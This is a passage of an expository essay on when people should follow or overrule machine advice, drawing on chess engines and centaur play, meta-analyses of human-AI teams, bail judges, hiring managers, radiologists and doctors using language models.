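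Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation can both occur. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while a person who has only heard that advice comes from an algorithm may expect it to be nearly perfect. Logg and colleagues also found that people gave too little weight to advice in general. A player might move 30 per cent of the way towards a coach's estimate and 40 per cent of the way towards an engine's, when she should have moved 90 per cent of the way towards the engine's. She would then trust the engine more than the coach but still rely on it too little.

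It can be reasonable to lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person. A program that misjudges a blocked position today will probably misjudge the same position tomorrow, whereas a coach who misjudges it may just have been tired. This would justify distrusting the program about blocked positions, but not abandoning it while it still has the better record overall, as participants in the 2015 experiments did.

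A machine's mistakes can affect trust only if the user notices them. In the restaurant game, one version of the adviser required participants to enter their own estimates of how the other diners would behave before it recommended a dish. With that version, people followed a faulty adviser less than a sound one. When the adviser did everything automatically, its errors did not make people follow it less.

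Expertise seems to make people more averse to algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues found that experts discounted such advice more than lay people did, as He and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. The Diplomacy veterans fit that pattern, as do many of the doctors and judges who overrule machines at work. The restaurant game suggests that just believing oneself an expert may have the same effect.

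The kind of task matters too. According to the same review, researchers have found aversion in moral decisions, medical diagnosis and bargaining, and appreciation where a task seems objective or people have used similar systems before. Chess meets both conditions for appreciation. A tournament player who has used Stockfish for years may be more likely to follow it without thinking, like the participant in the signal experiment who "got lazy", than to reject it. Researchers could test this by repeating the Lebanese experiment with identical answers, labelled as a master's for some players and as Stockfish's for others.

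Players who see only the final result of a game can fail to learn which advice to trust. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 participants each commanded five aircraft in six short naval battles. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend their carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. Participants saw their final score only at the end of each battle. The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, although sending them later and one by one worked better. After a bad result, participants often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack, which had less effect on the score.

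The experiment had no version with immediate feedback, so it can't show that the delay caused the mistake. But chess players will recognise the problem. A player who follows her coach's advice in the opening and loses a rook ending forty moves later may stop playing that opening.

### Correcting misplaced confidence

If overconfidence makes people ignore good advice, showing them their own errors should help. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 249 online participants, who answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI system's answers and could then change their own. The AI answered four of every six questions correctly. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for those who estimated it correctly.

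He and colleagues take this as evidence that an illusion of competence leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance could also make participants look overconfident. The score used was the one after advice, and rejecting good advice lowered it. A participant could therefore count as an overestimator because she had ignored the AI, even if her opinion of herself was no higher than anyone else's.

Half the participants then got a tutorial of four more questions, which showed them the correct answer to each and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their score fell by about a third, from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14.

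Better self-knowledge did not reliably lead to better use of advice. Participants who had overestimated themselves went from 46 to 51 per cent correct, a change that could easily be chance. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers improved from 27 to 41 per cent correct, which narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent correct. He and colleagues suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought and began to trust themselves over the AI.

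Chance may explain much of this. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often done unusually well by chance, and people who overestimate it have often done unusually badly, so both groups would tend to move back towards the average without any tutorial. Chance may also explain some of the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exact. When the researchers compared all participants who had the tutorial with all those who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. The tutorial may also have given participants the wrong idea of how reliable the AI was, since the AI was right on only two of the tutorial's four questions.

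Explanations have done little better. Highlighting the phrases behind the AI's answer had no measurable effect on the logic questions. In the restaurant game, a chart of the expected points for each dish increased how often people followed the advice from about 30 to 40 per cent, but only among the quarter who said they were least familiar with such games. It left those who said they were most familiar less aware of what was happening in the game.

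Another approach is to give people some control instead of trying to change their confidence. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that participants with money at stake were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A coach could do something similar by letting a pupil choose among the engine's top three moves when their evaluations are within a fifth of a pawn of each other. The pupil gives up little if she chooses badly, and may be more willing to play a move she has picked.

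Remedies for under-reliance and over-reliance can conflict. In research cited by He and colleagues, people accepted bad advice less often when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. The Lebanese players also decided first, and they ignored much good advice, though Bouacida and colleagues are unsure whether deciding first made them more or less willing to listen.

The club player can get feedback on her own errors more easily than most people. For a month, she could write down her choice in every position she discusses with her coach, before he gives his, and later have Stockfish judge all their disagreements, including the ones she would rather forget. If each question has two possible answers, and she is right 65 per cent of the time and the coach 85 per cent, with independent errors, she should expect to be right in about five of every twenty disagreements.

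## Whether a human who can overrule the program improves on it

Players who reject a stronger adviser's answers usually do worse as a result. But engines make mistakes too, and a player who overruled Stockfish only in the few positions it gets wrong would play better than Stockfish.

### Better than the human, or better than both

A human working with a program may do better than the human alone without doing better than the program alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write the two comparisons as differences, where P is performance, H the human and A the program:

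augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max[P(H), P(A)]

In the earlier example, the player is right on 65 of 100 two-choice questions and the machine on 95, with independent errors, so they disagree on about 36. If the player has the final say and keeps her own answer in half of those disagreements, choosing which half no better than chance, the pair gets 80 questions right. Augmentation is then +15 and synergy is −15. A coach who tested her with and without the machine would be pleased with the improvement, although she could have scored 95 by copying the machine's answers.

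With perfect judgement about whom to believe, she would have scored 98. She can add only three points, because she is right and the machine wrong on only about three questions. An override gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, so the pair beats the machine only if more than half of her overrides are right. If she overrode at random, only about one in eleven would be right. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", because it has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to worsen it.

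For some outcomes, we can only compare people with and without the program's help, because the program has no score of its own. One such outcome is how much people learn from the program, as when four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas and then solved more puzzles.

### Centaur chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a six-game match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another of the world's best players. Both could consult an engine during the games. Kasparov called this format advanced chess, and players later called a human-engine team a centaur. The engine was supposed to calculate and prevent blunders while the human supplied the plans. The match ended 3–3. It could not show whether a centaur beats an engine, because no engine played alone.

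Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 came closer to testing this, since humans, engines and centaurs could all enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with the help of three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, comparable to the club player's.

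Kasparov's explanation for their win, as Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise it, was that skill in managing several engines could make up for weaker chess. They can hardly have won by finding better moves than the grandmasters or the engines. Managing engines means deciding which one to consult, which lines deserve more computing time and what to do when two engines disagree, and none of that requires a grandmaster's skill at finding moves. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch later compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs, and found that success in one was not associated with success in the other.

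Engines playing alone did poorly in that first event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with many processors, entered and neither got through the main tournament. The only unaided engine in the quarter-finals lost badly to a grandmaster using a less powerful machine.

The later tournaments were less one-sided. A team running Hydra won the second (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the third, three unaided engines reached the tie-breaks for the final and were all eliminated, but so were a grandmaster and the Hydra team (Nickel, *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*). In the sixth, the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, came first in the qualifier (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich, the International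 Master who wrote Rybka, won the final.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) says that centaurs consistently won these tournaments, although engines were already superhuman. That is some evidence of synergy, but the tournaments weren't controlled experiments, since entrants had different computers, engines and opening preparation. Centaurs could also win more often just by outnumbering engines. If 40 centaurs and 5 engines enter a tournament, all equally strong, a centaur will win eight times out of nine. The strongest evidence of synergy is that some centaurs beat opponents with much better hardware, which a larger number of entries doesn't explain.

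In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. That year Kasparov still expected a centaur with the right operator to beat the best machines. One tournament can't settle whether engines had overtaken centaurs, but there is a plausible reason why they would. A 2005 engine missed things that a second engine or a longer search would find, so a person could help by organising the work. As engines and computers improved, they left less for a person to organise. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this as a moving boundary, in which the same human contribution can help in one decade and be redundant or harmful in the next.

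### Correspondence chess as a long-run test

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If a careful human can still add something to a modern engine, it should show in the world championship final.

World Correspondence Chess Championship finals used to produce many wins. Jon Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd in 2022 with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Nobody in that final except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Even the last-placed player's losses may not reflect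 bad moves, since one contributor checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions level.

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, with 17 players and 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws. The other ten games counted as wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. Those wins went to the ten players who had not already drawn with him, and they shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players because the ICCF could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part. By the time of Tani's 2026 report, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn.

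That makes about 183 games in two finals without a win at the board. If one player outplayed the other in even 2 per cent of games, the chance of seeing no wins in that many games would be about 2.5 per cent. So at this level, a player's own contribution almost never turns a draw into a win.

The players may still contribute something. Chess is probably a draw with good play, so once both sides have stopped making losing mistakes, further improvement can't show in the results. Matches between engines have the same problem. The Spectator Australia (2022) notes that they produce even fewer decisive games than matches between top humans, so the organisers of the main engine championship have to start games from prepared positions. A better test of correspondence players would also start from prepared positions, chosen to be difficult but not lost, and would include some engines with nobody to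 overrule them.

The finals show that the players have learned not to do harm. If they often replaced sound engine moves with bad ones, some would lose, because their opponents have engines too. Their synergy, measured in points, is close to zero rather than negative. They may accept nearly everything the engine recommends, or they may overrule it only between moves of equal value, and the results would look the same in both cases.

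Edwards gives examples of how human input used to help. In one game he reached a position already analysed in an opening book. The book's move was castling, which engines of the time also preferred because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. But in that endgame each side would have one bishop, on squares of opposite colours, and the defender could build a blockade that the extra pawn would never break. Edwards saw this and played a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to show the difference between the two endgames.

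Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried it in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to induce Osipov to advance a pawn three squares on the queen's side, after which he expected an attack with both rooks on the other side of the board to win. The first square took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the second, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and either player may claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else, and the game was drawn at move 119. His plan may have been sound, but the draw doesn't show whether it was.

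### A simulated centaur

A human in a centaur team forms her own opinion about the best move, then decides whether to follow it or the engine's. In a real game it is hard to tell which of these she has done badly. Shoresh and Loewenstein separated the two by simulating both.

Maia 1900, a program that imitates a strong club player, took the human's role, and a version of Leela of roughly equal strength took the machine's. Neither program searched ahead. Each proposed a move in every position, and if they agreed, the team played it. If they disagreed, a third program, the manager, had to choose one of the two moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, starting from each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black.

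Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers. One was a separate, stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two moves and picked the one it rated higher. They ran it at several search depths to see how much a manager's chess strength improved its choices. Another was a neural network trained only on game results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in training, the researchers played out the game after each of the two moves, with the current version of the manager in charge of the team. They then trained the next version to pick whichever player's move had led to the better result, and repeated the process. This manager saw the position but not the two proposed moves, so it had to learn in what kinds of position each player had a relative advantage.

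At each disagreement, the last manager simulated the rest of the game after each proposed move, with the better team member playing alone against an exact copy of the opponent. It then chose the move that had led to the better result.

| Who chose when Maia and Leela disagreed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela played alone) | 0.35 |
| Nobody (Maia played alone) | 0.40 |
| Stockfish at its shallowest setting | 0.48 |
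| Stockfish at its best setting as manager | 0.50 |
| Manager trained on results | 0.54 |
| Manager with foresight | 0.80 |

A manager that tossed a coin at each disagreement scored between Leela and Maia. All the other managers scored higher than either player alone, so the two players had different strengths that a manager could use.

A stronger manager helped surprisingly little. Playing alone, the Stockfish manager at its greatest depth would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent, but the team it managed never scored above 0.50, barely more than with the shallowest version. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, the likely reason is a "curse of knowledge". Stockfish ranks the two proposed moves by Q*, their value with perfect play afterwards, but Maia and Leela have to propose the team's later moves. Stockfish may choose a sacrifice because its search finds a winning follow-up. If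 that follow-up needs a quiet king move two moves later and neither Maia nor Leela proposes it, Stockfish can only choose between two mistakes.

A simpler explanation may be that deeper search seldom changes which of two moves looks better once the obvious blunders are ruled out, and even a shallow search rules out a move that loses a rook. Both explanations could be true, and these scores don't show how much each contributes.

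The trained manager did better because it had learned how this team's games turned out. Although nobody had taught it how pieces move, it had also learned some chess, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack than to others. But Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it predicted the moves Maia and Leela would propose.

They also looked for a rule that a person could use. The trained manager preferred Maia somewhat more often when the opponent had fewer pieces and less freedom to move, but all such differences were small. A simple weighted sum of fifteen features, such as material and the number of legal moves, chose the same player every time. A large network given the same features did achieve synergy, with a score of 0.47, so the features contained useful information, but in a combination too complicated for a person to use as a rule. In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko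 described programs as better at tactics and humans as better at positional play, particularly with pawn structures. Those traditional concepts do not separate Maia from Leela.

### When the engine is much stronger

A manager can improve on the stronger player more easily when the team is evenly matched. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia at 1900 and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, each tested against a Stockfish opponent of about its own strength. With the first network, the Stockfish manager and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, though this time the Stockfish manager did better than the trained one. With the two stronger networks, only the manager with foresight improved on Leela alone.

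The manager seldom chose Maia's move in these teams, yet the team scored clearly more than Leela alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that the weaker player makes few contributions, but that they matter a great deal. These contributions are also hard to learn because they are rare. A manager trained on thousands of disagreements in which Leela's move was better and a handful in which Maia's was will learn to pick Leela's.

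The 0.80 scored by the manager with foresight overstates what a human could add, because the manager had a perfect copy of the opponent and could steer towards the mistakes that opponent was about to make. It would probably gain something from any second opinion, even a mediocre engine's, because it could try both moves against the copy and choose the better one. The score therefore combines the value of Maia's humanlike judgement with the value of knowing how the opponent would reply. It shows that better choices were available among the proposed moves, but not that anyone without the copy could have recognised them.

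Unlike this manager, real centaurs could let the engine analyse for longer, have it analyse a move it had not considered, or change their minds after seeing its reply. Even the strongest Leela in the simulation did no search, so the gap in strength between a club player and a full-strength Stockfish is wider than in any team that Shoresh and Loewenstein tested.

### The same pattern outside chess

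In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 qualifying papers among more than 5,000. The 74 were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, so that they could average results measured on different scales.

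| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the teams did better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the person or the AI was stronger. The last two rows matter more to a chess player. People who were better than the AI improved with its advice and outperformed it, while people who were worse than the AI made the team perform worse than the AI alone.

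In over 95 per cent of these systems the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time on the reviews and 69 per cent with the AI, while on the birds they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

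Suppose people's errors were independent of the AI's and each question had two possible answers. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on the birds, people must have settled about 86 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves. On the hotel reviews, they settled about 60 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent if they had always trusted the AI. Choosing between the two answers at random can't beat the better adviser on average, so the people judging birds could tell fairly often which answer was right.

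The suggestion is only a hypothesis, because the people and the tasks also differ in other ways. Someone identifying a bird may be able to check the AI's answer immediately by looking at the beak in the picture again, while a reader who has missed what makes a review fake has no similar detail to recheck. If so, the ease of checking an answer matters as well as skill at the task.

Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and giving them an explanation, made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. Synergy was negative (−0.27) when people chose from fixed options, as a chess player does. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero but is significantly higher than the result for choices. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative tasks contain routine parts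 that the AI can take over. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was also positive (+0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to tell whether the true effect is positive or negative.

The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation went unexplained in the analysis. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems would more often be stronger than the human, and teams did worst when the AI was stronger.

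*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right, so people had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Experiments that did tended to show higher synergy, though the reanalysis describes this result as tentative. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. That makes sense if an explanation helps mainly by giving people something to check against the outcome. But experiments that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, and only new experiments that vary the feedback can show whether it causes the higher synergy.

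Freestyle players spent months with their engines and saw the result of every game, so they had more feedback than almost anyone in these experiments. This may be partly why they could improve on engines stronger than themselves.

### Corrections that exist and corrections that people can find

In the hotel study, if people's errors were independent of the AI's, people were right and the AI wrong on about 15 reviews in every 100. Someone who could pick out those reviews would have raised accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to 88 per cent, but the actual teams scored 69 per cent. Similarly, in the simulated chess teams with the strongest Leela, some of Maia's moves would still have improved the result, but neither a strong engine nor a trained network could identify them.

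Whether a human veto helps depends both on the cases in which the human is right to overrule the program and on those in which the human is wrong to. People who defend the veto often point to a case of the first kind. Such cases are easy to find and show that the human has something to contribute, but they aren't evidence that the veto helps overall. The human needs a way to tell the two kinds apart before the result is known.

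Chess offers one way of sorting that does not require the human to judge better than the engine. In 2017 Edwards, playing Evgeny Lobanov, found a bishop move in a well-known opening that both people and engines had overlooked. The move seems to lose a piece until a bishop sacrifice four moves later shows that White is winning, and an engine that stops searching before then will reject it. Edwards describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed". He chose the candidate, played the line out on the screen until the engine could find the win, and relied on its evaluation there. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

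The club player can do this at home whenever she prefers her own move to Stockfish's. She enters her move, plays the best replies for both sides and watches the evaluation. If it rises as the line goes on, her move may be better than the engine first judged, and she can let it analyse the original position for longer. If it falls, she has spent five minutes and learned the refutation. Most of her ideas will fail, perhaps ten out of eleven, but a failed idea does no harm if she tests it before playing it.

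## What happens when professionals overrule machine advice

Doctors, managers and judges regularly overrule machines, and it is much harder to find out whether they were right than it is in chess. A chess player who prefers her own move to Stockfish's can play out both at home and compare them, but a judge who jails a defendant despite a low risk score can't also release him to see what he would have done.

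Professionals often find out late whether a decision was right, as when an employer learns only after a year whether a new employee was worth hiring. People may also disagree about what counts as success outside games like chess, where the goal is to win. A court, for example, has to weigh public safety against the liberty of people who may be innocent. And a machine may be better at only part of the job. A program that reads chest X-rays more accurately than most radiologists may have no information about the patient's fever.

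### Clinicians and formulas

The question goes back to Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas in the 1950s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, the person puts the same information through a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and accepts the result.

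The mechanical method can use human judgments, such as an interviewer's ratings or a nurse's record of how ill a patient looks. The equation then determines how much each rating counts, and that weight doesn't change from day to day.

Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared professionals' predictions with those made by formula, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Even where a formula was not substantially better, it may still have been the better choice because it costs almost nothing to run.

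These comparisons set a person against a formula, so they don't show what happens when the person sees the formula's answer and can reject it. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, that arrangement gave worse results on average than the machine alone when the machine was stronger than the person.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. It is hard to measure whether a judge's overrides improve on the score, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

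Suppose the score recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants. The judge also detains 20, but she releases ten people the score recommended detaining and detains ten it recommended releasing. Of the 70 people whom both would release, seven miss court or commit a new offence, compared with three of the ten she released against the score's recommendation.

The people the judge released against the score had a failure rate of 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the others she released. Whether her overrides helped depends on how many of the ten people she jailed in their place would have failed if released, which the court's files can't show. If five of them would have failed, following the score would have led to 12 failures instead of the judge's ten, so her overrides helped. If only one would have failed, following the score would have led to eight, so they did harm.

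The files can also make the judge's decisions look better than they were. None of the ten people she detained went on to offend, so she will never find a mistake when she looks back at her harsh decisions. Managers have a similar problem, because the applicants they reject never do the job. So do doctors, who seldom order further tests on a patient whose scan they consider clear.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

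Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated what would have happened if detained defendants had been released. They studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. Cases were assigned to 62 judges largely according to who was on duty, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a given level, and their cases show roughly what happens when all such people go free.

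For each level of risk, the researchers plotted the share of defendants each judge released against the share of those released who failed. They drew a line through the points and read off the failure rate at 100 per cent release. From these rates they estimated what the failure rate would have been at different release rates if the score alone had decided whom to release. They could then compare each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge did not look unskilled merely for being lenient.

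Judges overrode the score in 18 per cent of cases. They rejected about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. Earlier research had found that such scores can do much better than a judge working alone. These judges saw the score and still did worse than the score would have alone. The failure rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the score.

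About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and about 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the averages also suggest that the judges did worse than random release. Of the people they released, 15.9 per cent went on to fail, while the researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have failed if everyone had been released.

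The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. When the researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group, the two groups overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, a law degree and political party did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

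The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the score left out. For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted its decisions from the facts available to the score. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever else they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that their extra considerations were mostly noise.

In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, and the failure rate did not detectably change.

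The researchers put a judge in the weaker group only if she was at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the score, and they put everyone else in the stronger group. A judge who was 85 per cent likely to be worse than the score therefore counted as strong. Because the stronger group may include judges who did not override well, the differences between the groups only hint at what good overriding looks like.

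Judges who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 between their estimated performance in the two halves after an adjustment for chance. Letting only the best judges override would still be difficult, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each.

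### Managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier draft of the paper, workers stayed about 15 per cent longer once the firms used the test. Managers could still hire an applicant with a worse result over one with a better result.

The researchers compared managers who faced similar applicants but differed in how often they seemed to hire against the test. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers on average. They should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions because they had noticed something useful in an interview.

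This evidence is indirect. It compares managers who followed the test to different degrees, so it doesn't show how well the test would have chosen alone. A manager who makes many exceptions may also be worse at keeping staff, in which case her hires would leave sooner even if she chose them well. The earlier draft concluded that managers overrule the test because they are biased, not because they are better informed. The published paper is more cautious about blaming bias. Under either conclusion, a minority of managers may have made good exceptions, as the minority of judges did, but the averages can't show who they were or what they knew.

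The draft measured the match between worker and job by how long people stayed, which matters to a firm that has to train replacements. But a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after eight months to a mediocre one who stays for two years. That preference would count as a mistake in an evaluation based on time in the job.

### Radiologists with an AI prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used old cases to avoid the problem of missing outcomes. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, and compared their answers with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists assessed every patient, including those nobody would have sent for further tests. "Correct" therefore means agreement with this panel, which may sometimes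 be wrong.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one who had it 85 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that perfectly combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's judgement would have raised this to 88 per cent.

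Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which is the information a good override would use, reduced their average deviation from the panel by 4 per cent.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped when their own unaided judgment was unsure, and hurt when that judgment was confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

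Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors that occur together. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same image. An invented case shows how the second error works. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 30 per cent. If she treats it as a second witness, she should combine the odds:

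odds = (0.3/0.7) × [(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9)] ≈ 1.65

That is a probability of 62 per cent. But there is only one shadow, and the AI has added no new evidence about it, so she should stay at 30 per cent. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists counted the AI's evidence at about a quarter of its face value. With the model's weights, she would end up at about 40 per cent, which is still too high even though she gave the AI little credit.

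The radiologists gave probabilities, so the experiment has no simple override rate. About 48 per cent of them improved with the AI's help. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. People with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

The researchers also worked out how a hospital should divide the cases. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was seldom the best option. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own judgment, many more patients would benefit from having both.

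### Doctors with a language model

Unlike a prediction that appears on a doctor's screen automatically, a chatbot gives advice only when she asks for it, and the quality of the advice depends on what she asks. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. All had their usual resources, such as reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Experts who didn't know which doctors had used it marked the answers.

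*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors had a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 per cent. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

Some of the doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it, but the trial did not measure how often this happened. The researchers also suggest that doctors wrote poor prompts or stuck to their first ideas. A doctor who asks GPT-4 only about a drug's side effects never sees its diagnosis, so she hasn't overruled it.

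Other trials have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in cases with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it, a better result than for diagnosis. Advice may help more when a good answer consists of many considerations, because a doctor can add one she has forgotten without giving up any of her own.

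*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a radiology experiment in which doctors were more accurate overall with a language model's advice, but the gain depended on the form of the advice. Accuracy was 5 points higher than without advice when doctors saw the model's standard answer, and 2.5 points higher when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

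The people who knew least gained the most from machine advice. Someone with no answer of their own has little reason to overrule a machine's. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of the students with a model identified the disease, and none of the others did.

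All of these experiments used prepared cases, but a trial in Kenya, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed real patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients in primary care, to use their electronic records with or without a language model's help. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

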